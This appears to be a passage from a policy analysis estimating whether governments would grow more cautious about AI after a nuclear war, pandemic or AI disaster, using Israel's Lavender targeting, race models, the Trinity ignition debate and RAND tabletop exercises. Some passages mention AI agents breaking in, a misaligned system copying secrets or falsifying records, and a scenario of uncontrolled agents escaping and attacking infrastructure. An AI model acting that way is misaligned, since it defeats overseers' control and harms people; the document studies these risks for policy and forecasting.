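Israel is the best-documented case of an army using AI heavily just after a national trauma. On 7 October 2023 Hamas and other armed groups from Gaza killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. The attackers disabled cameras and remote-controlled guns along the border, and Israeli commanders had dismissed warnings from soldiers who watched the fence. After the attack, the army made greater use of AI systems it had developed before the war, though it might have concluded that it relied too heavily on machines.

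Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, described in +972 Magazine two AI systems that the Israeli army used to select targets. A system called the Gospel recommended buildings to attack, and one called Lavender estimated how likely each person in Gaza was to be a militant. In April 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. The army had checked a sample of several hundred and found that the system was right about 90 percent of the time. It then allowed officers to act on the results without examining the underlying evidence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

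The army denied that an AI system decided who was a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for comparing sources of intelligence, and said that analysts had to check every target independently. The anonymous officers may have seen only part of the process, but other evidence supports their account of looser rules. In December 2024 the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reported that on the day of the Hamas attack, commanders gave mid-ranking officers authority to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, including strikes on low-ranking fighters. In earlier wars with Hamas, the limit had often been zero and had rarely reached ten. Commanders halved the new limit for many strikes in November 2023, amid international criticism.

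By this account, the officers had measured an error rate of about one in ten and accepted it. Their perception of the hazard barely changed, but their tolerance for risk rose sharply, and the people who bore that risk were on the other side.

Later figures suggest how many of the dead were civilians. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters made up about 17 percent of the total. The army disputed the figures, and some of the other dead were probably fighters it had not identified. The figures also don't show how many people died because of AI. Commanders willing to accept 20 civilian deaths for one junior fighter would have killed many people using ordinary intelligence alone,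 but AI gave them far more targets to strike under those relaxed rules.

Israel's government survived the October 2023 attack, its army was intact, and it was fighting a much weaker enemy. Outsiders know about Lavender, the army's AI targeting system, because Israel also had a free press. A government that survived a nuclear war would be angrier and under less scrutiny. After a pandemic there might be no enemy to target, and this case would be a much weaker guide to what a government would do.

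### Which kinds of caution would grow

A security-led government would probably protect AI systems against theft much better than companies do now. It would vet staff, isolate data centres from the internet and limit who could use the strongest models. It would try to keep dangerous knowledge about codes and pathogens secret. Its officers would want reliable weapons, especially where a failure could kill their own troops, and they would be reluctant to let a machine launch nuclear missiles.

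Military control of AI after a catastrophic war would probably weaken most kinds of caution that depend on outsiders. Independent testers would need clearances that the government could withdraw, and news of accidents might not leave the unit where they happened. Developers would lose the ability to refuse a use they thought unsafe. Protections against surveillance would weaken, and enemy civilians would be less safe. The officials in charge would find it hardest to delay a system that seemed likely to give them an advantage over an enemy they had just fought.

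Misalignment would fall between these groups. Measures against spies also help against a misaligned AI system, since both might try to copy secrets, falsify records or reach the outside world. A general might listen more closely to an adviser who called such a system a possible traitor in the data centre than to one who talked about alignment research. Michael's fear of hidden backdoors suggests that defence officials can already think this way. But an officer who suspects a spy normally tightens security and carries on with the project, and OpenAI responded to its agents' break-ins in much the same way. Military and security institutions would be more likely to build a dangerous system under tight security than to decide against building it.

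The forecast should be more optimistic if someone in the government has what Rickover had: technical knowledge, a secure post and the authority to keep a system out of service even when commanders want it. Hegseth's memorandum created no such position, and the Barrier Removal Board exists to overrule the people whose jobs come closest to it.

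## How losses and rivalry change the risk worth taking

A government can fear AI more after a catastrophe than it did before and still have better reasons to use it. The risk worth taking depends on how good life would be if an AI system worked, how bad it would be if the system failed, and what life would be like without the system, all of which a catastrophe can change.

### The cost of waiting

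Suppose a government must choose between deploying a powerful AI system now and waiting. A system that works yields V, and one that fails yields −L. If the chance of failure is p, deploying is worth (1 − p)V − pL on average. Waiting yields W. Deploying therefore looks better than waiting when

p < (V − W)/(V + L)

The fraction on the right is the highest chance of failure that the government should accept. In a country at peace, V and L might both be 100. W might be 60, because people can live fairly well without the system while engineers test it. The limit is then 40/200, or 20 percent. If a war wrecks the country's farms and power stations and W falls to 10, the limit rises to 90/200, or 45 percent.

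Officials who put the chance of failure at 25 percent before the war should have refused to deploy the system. Even if the war frightened them into raising their estimate to 40 percent, they should now deploy it. Like the minister in the power-grid example, they would be accepting what they see as a greater danger, without necessarily having become careless.

Suppose the survivors also value what they have left so highly that L rises to 400. The limit falls to 90/500, or 18 percent, slightly below where it started. Grief might make people feel this way, but they would also have a practical reason. A country with only ten power stations left may not recover from an AI failure that ruins all ten, whereas a country with hundreds can recover from losing that many. If a second disaster could wipe out humanity, L might be far higher than 400.

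Both stories make sense because W measures how badly off the survivors already are, and L measures how much further they could fall. With W at 10, L would have to reach 350 to bring the limit back to 20 percent. V could also change, because an AI system that designs machinery is worth less to a country with no factories. If V fell to 50 while L stayed at 100, the limit would be about 27 percent.

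Anything that makes waiting more bearable lowers the limit. If foreign food and generators raised W from 10 to 40, with V and L at 100, the limit would drop from 45 to 30 percent. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a student thesis, describes a related question that the economist Charles Jones has studied: if AI makes people richer but might kill them, how rich must they become before they stop using it? A catastrophe would instead make people poorer, moving them further from the point where stopping makes sense.

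### Gambling to recover a loss

The formula assumes that officials average the possible outcomes, but most people don't. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) offered people a choice between a sure gain of 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Four in five took the sure gain, although the gamble was worth 3,200 on average. When the same sums were losses, 92 percent preferred the gamble, although they would lose more on average. People tended to avoid risk when they stood to gain and to seek it when they faced a sure loss.

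What counts as a loss depends on the reference point, the situation that a person treats as normal. Kahneman and Tversky estimated in 1992 that a loss typically hurts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases, and that each further unit of gain or loss matters slightly less. Suppose an official in the ruined country, where W is 10 and V and L are 100, takes the odds at face value. By those estimates, she would accept a failure risk of up to about 27 percent if she had come to see the ruins as normal. If she still measured everything against her life before the war, when W was 60, she would accept up to about 43 percent. So survivors who kept comparing their lives with what they had lost might take more risks than those who had got used to the ruins.

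The basic findings are sound. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated 17 of the original choices with 4,098 people in 19 countries and got the expected result for 16 of them, although most of the effects were smaller than in 1979. In another well-known problem, a disease threatens 600 people. Under one programme, 400 of them will certainly die. Under the other, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that everyone does. Most people choose the gamble, but they switch to the certain option if the experimenter describes it as saving 200 people. Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren't Better Decision Makers* (2014) reports research in which politicians showed the same basic weaknesses as everyone else.

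Politicians may show these tendencies less strongly than other people. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2017) tested Dutch members of parliament, who departed from strict averaging in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. In *How politicians make decisions under risk*, politicians were less drawn to gambles than students were when both faced losses.

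Linde and Vis also found that the politicians' reference point depended more on votes than on policy. A leader may therefore gamble to recover popularity or power when the country would do better to wait. Political scientists call this *gambling for resurrection*. George Downs and David Rocke argued in 1994 that a leader who will lose office if a war ends badly has a reason to keep fighting, since a lucky victory would save him and a worse defeat would make little difference to him. In the threshold formula, such a leader's personal W and L are both zero, because he loses office either way. His limit is 100/100, so he would accept almost any risk.

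Germany's leaders took a gamble of this kind in January 1917, when they approved unrestricted submarine attacks on shipping. The navy's chief of staff had promised that the attacks would make Britain seek peace within five months, but the leaders knew the attacks would probably also bring the United States into the war. The United States declared war in April, Britain fought on, and Germany lost. The political scientist Hein Goemans argues that the German leaders feared a revolution if the war ended in a disappointing peace. After a catastrophe, a discredited ruler could see an untested AI system as a similar last chance. He would have more reason to hesitate if he thought a failure would kill him too.

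These results don't transfer neatly to governments. Barberis (2012), in *Thirty Years of Prospect Theory in Economics*, describes prospect theory as widely regarded as the best account of how people judge risk in experiments, which leaves open how well it works elsewhere. Participants in experiments usually know the odds, decide alone and risk little or nothing. A cabinet argues with its advisers, can test an AI system before deploying it everywhere, and may contain people with different reference points. The theory is also easy to misuse in hindsight, by assuming that a leader who gambled must have felt he was losing. It makes desperate risk-taking plausible, but it doesn't show how much more risk a ruined state would accept.

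### Racing a rival

Waiting is also worth less if somebody else might act first. The country at peace had a limit of 20 percent. Suppose that if it waits, there is a 50 percent chance that a rival deploys a system just as likely to fail. The rival's failure would harm the country as much as its own would, and the rival's success would be worth nothing to it. If deploying first would stop the rival from deploying, the country's limit rises to 47 percent, even though no catastrophe has happened. For the careful survivors, with W at 10 and L at 400, the same rivalry raises the limit from 18 to 32 percent, because restraint no longer guarantees their safety.

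Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would trade for speed. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

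A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is high, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when µ is low.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But disaster also becomes slightly more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which gives an expected loss of ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens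 at *s* = µ/(*en*). This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If every team can see everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team could overtake by choosing *s* − Δ, which would also be the second team's expected payoff. Staying behind would give it *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can ensure that overtaking has no advantage by choosing *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*. A close race is therefore much more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

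| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) |
| Only its own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) |

The first row's formula for disaster applies when µ is below *en*; above that, the risk is zero. The second row's formula applies when µ is below *en* − *e* + 1; above that, the risk is (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ). The third row's formula applies when µ is below *e*; above that, it gains an extra term, (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ). Setting µ at 1 gives the following chances of disaster.

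| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams either makes the race more dangerous or leaves the risk unchanged. Adding teams has the same effect, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because none of them can tell that it is behind.

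The percentages depend on made-up units and don't forecast the risk from real AI projects. The model also leaves out negotiation. In *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a race to the bottom is unlikely because the competitors have better options, such as choosing at random who drops out. The model's numbers support this. Two teams with an enmity of 1 and no information each expect a payoff of 0.25 from racing. If they tossed a coin and let the winner build its AI with complete safety, each would expect 0.5. But the loser would have to trust the winner and keep its own promise to stop, which would be hard for governments that have just fought a nuclear war with each other.

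### Fewer rivals, angrier rivals

A catastrophe would probably reduce the number of competitors. If only one actor could still build advanced AI, the race would end, at least until another recovered. If two or more could, the benefit might be small. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the danger depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Going from five moderately hostile teams (enmity 0.5, product 2.5) to two bitter enemies (enmity 1, product 2) lowers the chance of disaster only from 60 to 50 percent. If everyone's capability is known, the chance is 67 percent in both cases.

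After a nuclear war, enmity could exceed 1, meaning that each side would prefer an AI disaster to the other's victory. Armstrong and colleagues left that case out. If their first formula still held at an enmity of 1.5, two surviving teams would face a 67 percent chance of disaster, more than the five moderately hostile teams that existed before the war. A pandemic might reduce the number of rivals without making them hate each other so much. This difference gives some support to Tomasik's argument, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that war in particular makes a reckless race likely.

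Survivors would also know less about one another's AI capabilities. AI companies now publish test scores and release models that their competitors can study, but much of this would stop if networks failed or governments imposed secrecy. Survivors might not even know their own capabilities until they had counted their working chips and surviving engineers. According to the model, this ignorance should make the race safer.

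A cautious forecaster might object to relying on this result, because the model assumes that teams correctly judge the range of possible capabilities. Real governments can assume the worst when they know little about a rival. American officials in the Second World War knew little about Germany's atomic programme and raced against it, although Germany had mostly given it up by 1942. Secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge.

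### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

The scientists in that race also had to consider whether their work might destroy the world. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller pointed out that an atomic bomb would produce temperatures never before seen on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to fuse the nuclei around them, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hydrogen in the oceans might do the same. Oppenheimer was worried enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton.

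Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, checked the idea and found it incredibly unlikely. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he told the journalist John Horgan that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Emil Konopinski then did more detailed calculations, which he, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up in a secret report in 1946.

The physicists compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation. A fire could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Where they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption, for example that nitrogen nuclei would react almost whenever they collided with enough energy. Even then, the losses were always at least about 1.6 times the gains. The margin was narrowest at a temperature above 100 billion degrees, far hotter than any bomb could make the large volume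 of air needed to start a fire. A further kind of radiation loss widened the margin. But their report mentioned a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work.

The report gave no probability of disaster. The famous figure of about three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, she wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been higher than that, and that calculations put the chance slightly lower.

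Bethe rejected this account. He wrote in 1976 that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Philip Ball, in Nautilus, questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quotations match his 1956 memoir almost word for word. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Kent agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced the figure. But because he knew of no attempt by Compton to correct the article, he infers that Compton probably did say it. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary in 2000 that Compton had made the number up.

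Bethe had earlier sounded less certain. According to Time, he told a Senate committee soon after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and Bethe (1946) called public concern about a chain reaction "very well taken". He may have been choosing his words carefully for the public, since he told Horgan that he had been completely certain at the time of the first test.

If Compton did use a limit of three in a million, it was strict in that, under the threshold formula, it treated the end of the world as about 330,000 times as great a loss as going without the bomb. But it was loose in terms of expected deaths. The world then had about 2.3 billion people, so a risk of that size amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, even without counting people who would never be born. Kent calculated that, to match ordinary policy on radiation, a physics experiment should carry a risk of global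 catastrophe of no more than about one in a thousand trillion per year. Physicists at a peacetime laboratory lose little by waiting, whereas Compton thought that waiting might let Hitler get the bomb first.

Compton later recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. But according to Nautilus, he and Oppenheimer decided that the German threat left them no choice but to continue while they investigated the danger. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, adds that if Teller had been right, a secret German bomb could have destroyed the world as easily as an American one. Stopping the American project would therefore not have removed the danger, as in the example of the rival whose system might fail too. Sharing the calculation with German physicists might have, but neither side could easily do that during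 a war.

The Germans had a similar worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear chain reaction might continue out of control. He got no definite answer. Germany never seriously pursued the bomb, but that was because its scientists doubted they could build one in time to affect the war, not because Hitler disliked the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star. The historians Bowler and Morus (2020) write that the Allies learned only after the war that their fear of a Nazi bomb had been unfounded.

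Germany had surrendered by the time the Americans tested their bomb on 16 July 1945. The project continued because Japan was still fighting, and because Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether he had the weapon, as *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes. The night before the test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* notes that officials sometimes emphasised the project's origins in fear of the Nazis because they found this easier to justify than its later stages. Survivors of a catastrophe could likewise keep citing a rival's AI programme to justify their own after the rival had stopped being a threat.

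This episode is better evidence that a frightened country can still stop to check than that scientists will gamble with the world to win a race. People sometimes cite it as proof of such gambling, but it is weak evidence, since the physicists who did the calculations believed they had ruled the disaster out. Ord thinks the check was not thorough enough for the stakes, because secrecy prevented outside review and the scientists wanted the answer that would let them continue. He doubts that such a calculation was 99 percent reliable, and points to the Castle Bravo test, where experts with more time and knowledge badly underestimated a bomb's power.

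AI developers have no comparable equation for misalignment that would let them calculate a margin such as 1.6. A government would have to estimate p largely by judgement, and hunger and fear of a rival would give it reasons to prefer a low number. Ord suggests appointing one team to make the best case against going ahead and another to analyse the danger independently. Even a ruined country could probably find enough scientists for both teams, but they would need access to the system and leaders willing to hear that it was too dangerous to use.

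## Estimating the answer for a nuclear war, a pandemic and an AI disaster

Three numbers are enough for a rough estimate. Let *s* be the chance that security-state actors lead whatever government controls AI after the catastrophe. Let *a* be the chance that they would be more cautious about AI than their predecessors, and *b* the same chance for civilian leaders, including company executives. The overall chance of greater caution is then

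*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

All the inputs in the table are illustrative judgements. A reader who weighed the same evidence differently could reasonably change any of them by 0.1 or more.

| Catastrophe | *s* | *a* | *b* | Chance of greater caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Pandemic | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| AI-caused disaster | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

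In the nuclear case, security officials contribute 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, and civilians contribute 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, which gives a 29 percent chance that leaders would be more cautious. Leaders count as more cautious only if they would accept more delay or cost to make AI safer, not if they merely fear it more. The other 71 percent includes leaders who would be about as careful as their predecessors, so it is not the chance that leaders would be reckless.

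### Nuclear war

Governments might take control of advanced AI even without a war. For *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five policy experts spent three hours estimating the chance that a project led by the American government would build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. Officials would decide when the project starts and stops training, and the government would acquire the finished model. The group's average estimate was 34 percent, assuming that the system first appears in the United States by 2035. The forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent.

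A nuclear war could plausibly double that chance and put soldiers in charge of the project, because the armed forces would keep their chain of command better than civilian ministries. The estimate for *s* is therefore 0.7. The figure should be lower if a legislature is still meeting, or if most of the working data centres are in a country that stayed out of the war. It should be higher if the enemy can still attack.

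Lasting hostility, like that of the Turkish veterans, would make security officials reluctant to delay a system that might help them against an enemy, so *a* is low. But Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum is a reason not to put it below 0.2, because it shows that officials were already in a hurry, which makes it easier for survivors to be more careful than they were. The NSA's request for a pause in cryptography research also shows that a security agency will sometimes give up an advantage. If the enemy had lost its data centres, or an AI system's false warning had started the war, *a* might be 0.4.

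The evidence about civilian leaders is mixed, so *b* is 0.5. Studies of disaster survivors conflict, and elected politicians listened to the atomic scientists on some questions but overruled them on others. Foreign aid would raise *b*, while famine or a leader who needed a quick success would lower it.

The crisis exercise closest to this case concerns rivalry between the United States and China. RAND, an American research organisation, has been running two-hour games in which players advise a fictional president on an AI crisis. Rich Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, and says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness".

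*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then an American company that claimed to have reached AGI asked the government for support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

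Players facing the same scenario therefore gave opposite advice, depending on which danger they ranked first. After a nuclear war, more officials would rank the enemy first, which is a reason to keep *a* low. But Predd and colleagues don't report how many players took each side, and nobody in the game had just lost a city, so the exercise can't confirm a value of 0.2.

### Pandemic

A pandemic would leave most civilian institutions standing. But a disease that killed hundreds of millions would strain police and food supplies far more than COVID-19 did, so *s* is 0.4 rather than lower.

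After a pandemic, security officials would have no defeated enemy to fear, so *a* is slightly higher than for nuclear war. It is still only 0.25 because American officials responded to the anthrax letters of 2001 by expanding dangerous research as well as regulating it. For civilians, *b* is again 0.5. They would have seen a disaster that experts had warned about for years, but many would see AI as a way to get vaccines.

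Two exercises tested a harder version of this case, in which AI had helped make the virus. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes a game held at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Its 14 senior participants came from security, public health, biotechnology and AI. In the scenario, extremists posing as a biotechnology start-up use AI design tools to turn a mild childhood virus into one that invades the nervous system. It kills 60 million people in about a year, less than 1 percent of the world's population. AI tools also speed up the search for a vaccine.

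In the discussion, participants called for safeguards on biological AI tools and an official international forum to deal with the risks. They also warned against restricting science too much. Two of the 14 participants worked for Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, so the group may have been more alert to the downsides of regulation than a typical cabinet. Still, participants wanted to keep most of the technology even right after imagining an AI-assisted massacre.

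*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of RAND games, with 119 participants in ten runs. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better surveillance and early warning of disease. They debated whether to restrict AI models or target the specific groups that might misuse them.

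If players hesitated to restrict AI even when it had contributed to the pandemic, leaders would have less reason to restrict it after a natural one, so the estimate of 0.40 may be slightly too high. For a pandemic that investigators traced to an AI tool, one might raise *a* to 0.4 and *b* to 0.65, which gives 0.55. If the government instead suspected an enemy attack, with *s* at 0.6 and *a* at 0.2, the result would fall to 0.32.

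### A disaster caused by AI

An AI disaster would look like an attack at first, which would favour security officials. But they would need help from the companies' engineers to understand what had happened, and the disaster might leave the civilian government intact. The estimate of 0.6 for *s* takes these considerations into account.

Civilian leaders would probably become more careful, because the lesson would be about AI itself. A frightening incident can affect someone who had wanted to move fast, as it did Sam Altman of OpenAI. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

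However, a *b* of 0.8 is the chance of some additional caution, and the chance of stopping is much lower. Fortune (2026) noted that the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* that July did not ask any company to slow down at that moment. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had spoken to many of them, said they did not want a pause.

National pride could also hold leaders back. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran games with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 in each country. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the players' government had funded its developer. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. The officials also had no independent way to check what the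 developer told them about the model's risks.

The best evidence for *a* comes from a RAND game about AI agents that escape human control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the game over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts, and only the last group consisted entirely of officials. In every run, the players acted as members of the committee that advises the president on national security. In the first half, a cyberattack by an unknown attacker takes over vehicles, robots and power systems and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading around the world.

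In every run, players wanted to shut down vulnerable machines and strike back at the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also thought cooperation with China was vital. But in every run, some players argued that the country would need more AI to defend itself. An *a* of 0.55 fits these mixed reactions, though a two-hour game can't reproduce grief or exhaustion, and fighting one rogue system is easier than giving up a useful new one.

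Before players knew who was responsible, they disagreed about what to do because they suspected different culprits. If China had launched the attack, they said, it would be an act of war, and the United States should prepare for a fight over Taiwan. A government that wrongly blamed a rival for an AI disaster might therefore behave as it would after a nuclear war, with a 0.29 chance of greater caution instead of 0.65. A one-in-four chance of that mistake would lower the estimate for an AI disaster to 0.56.

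### Which inputs matter most

In the nuclear case, reducing *s* from 0.7 to 0.4 raises the chance of greater caution from 0.29 to 0.38. Raising *a* from 0.2 to 0.5 instead raises it to 0.50. Both inputs change by 0.3, but the change in *a* has more than twice the effect, so the attitudes of security officials matter more here than their share of power. Their share of power matters only to the extent that their attitudes differ from those of civilians, so changing *s* has no effect when *a* and *b* are both 0.5.

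For a pandemic, civilians' attitudes matter most because civilians are more likely to lead. Raising *b* by 0.3 would add 0.18 to the estimate, while raising *a* by 0.3 would add 0.12.

The nuclear estimate varies widely when all three inputs change together. A hopeful forecaster might choose 0.5, 0.4 and 0.65, which gives about 0.53, while a gloomy one might choose 0.85, 0.1 and 0.35, which gives about 0.14. Most of that range is below 0.5.

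Since *a* matters so much, it helps to know what security officials think now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 American national security professionals between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Nearly half had worked in the defence department. Forty percent thought there was at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. Among those who answered both questions, 61 percent put the chance of a catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI.

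These people are more worried than Hegseth's memorandum suggests, which could justify raising *a* a little. But 93 percent of them had worked on AI policy or risk, so they may know more about it than the officers who would emerge from a bunker. Their most common worry was an adversary misusing AI, which 72 percent ranked among the three biggest threats to national security. That fear could lead them to race after a war. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the survey's lead author noted that the summer's loss-of-control incidents all happened after the survey closed, and was sure they would have influenced the answers.

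### Comparing the estimate with expert forecasts

Few forecasters have asked directly what a disaster would do to AI policy. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports one attempt, a two-day workshop with about 20 participants. An average of five or six of them answered each question. They gave a 10 percent chance that by 2025 the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI, and a 30 percent chance if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first.

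The workshop's forecast had tripled, but the participants still expected no limit. They also set a low threshold for a moderate catastrophe, which only had to prompt a public statement of concern from a senior leader of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. A disaster that killed millions would presumably have a larger effect. The estimate of 0.65 is compatible with this forecast because leaders can become more careful without passing a law against large training runs.

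*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, is more useful as a baseline. It gathered predictions from AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75 percent chance by 2034. Governments could therefore easily become stricter without a catastrophe.

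The median expert estimated that if AI advances rapidly, it would account for about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity. If it advances slowly, the share would be about 30 percent. If nuclear war and pandemics account equally for the rest, the average chance that survivors would be more cautious about AI is about 55 percent with rapid progress and 44 percent with slow progress. This calculation assumes that an AI disaster of that size would leave people in control of AI, which it might not.

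### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers one government, but several might survive with working data centres, and the least careful could set the pace for the others. If two powers each had a 29 percent chance of becoming more careful after a nuclear war, the chance that both did would be about 8 percent if their attitudes were unrelated and 29 percent if they always moved together.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of disaster might not slow such a race at all. In a simplified version of the model, an AI system is worth *V* to the country that builds it first and nothing to its rival, while a failure causes each country a loss of *D*. The chance of failure is *p* whichever country builds it. Going first is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*, and letting the rival go first is worth −*pD*. The difference is (1 − *p*)*V*, which does not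 depend on *D*, so even a country that has just learned how terrible disasters are still gains by going first. Tan concludes that smaller disasters will not deter a winner-takes-all race.

This conclusion depends on the rival being certain to go ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets states choose a moratorium and reaches the opposite conclusion, because a moratorium is in a state's own interest if losing control of AI would be harmful enough. Tan accepts that an agreement can be stable if countries choose before the race begins, but argues that fear no longer helps once they are racing. A catastrophe that shut down every major data centre might let countries choose again before a race begins, but one that left two rivals with working projects would be closer to Tan's model.

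Attitudes also change with time. Suppose that ten years after a nuclear war, civilians have regained much of their power and *s* has fallen to 0.4, but memories have faded and *b* has fallen to 0.35. With *a* still at 0.2, the result is 0.29, the same as at the beginning, because the return of ordinary politics offsets the fading fear.

Institutions can preserve a lesson after people stop thinking about it. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) compares the responses to several crises and concludes that the opportunity for reform passes as attention moves on. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments strengthened the G20 and created the Financial Stability Board, with much of the work building on existing institutions. Both bodies still monitor the world economy. The 2017 WannaCry cyberattack infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a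 day, but it led to little international regulation because no institution had the authority or the plans to act. Chatham House expects the best results when a crisis harms all the major powers alike, which a nuclear war might not do.

Finally, leaders may want safety but be unable to achieve it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, for example because powerful chips had spread widely or a developer had released a dangerous model. A nuclear war might destroy many of the chips, but copies of a released model could survive on ordinary hard drives. The war could also kill the few people able to test the model or trace who was using it.

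A forecaster can allow for this by multiplying the result by the chance that careful leaders would still have the staff, equipment and time they needed. If that chance were 60 percent after an AI disaster, the estimate of 0.65 would fall to 0.39. The chance would be higher for a government that kept backup teams of AI specialists in several cities.

### Common errors

Five mistakes are easy to make when choosing the inputs, and each leaves a recognisable sign in the argument.

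| Error | Sign | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the makers of a weapon as its victims | The argument quotes Oppenheimer but nobody from Hiroshima | Which of these people would hold power? |
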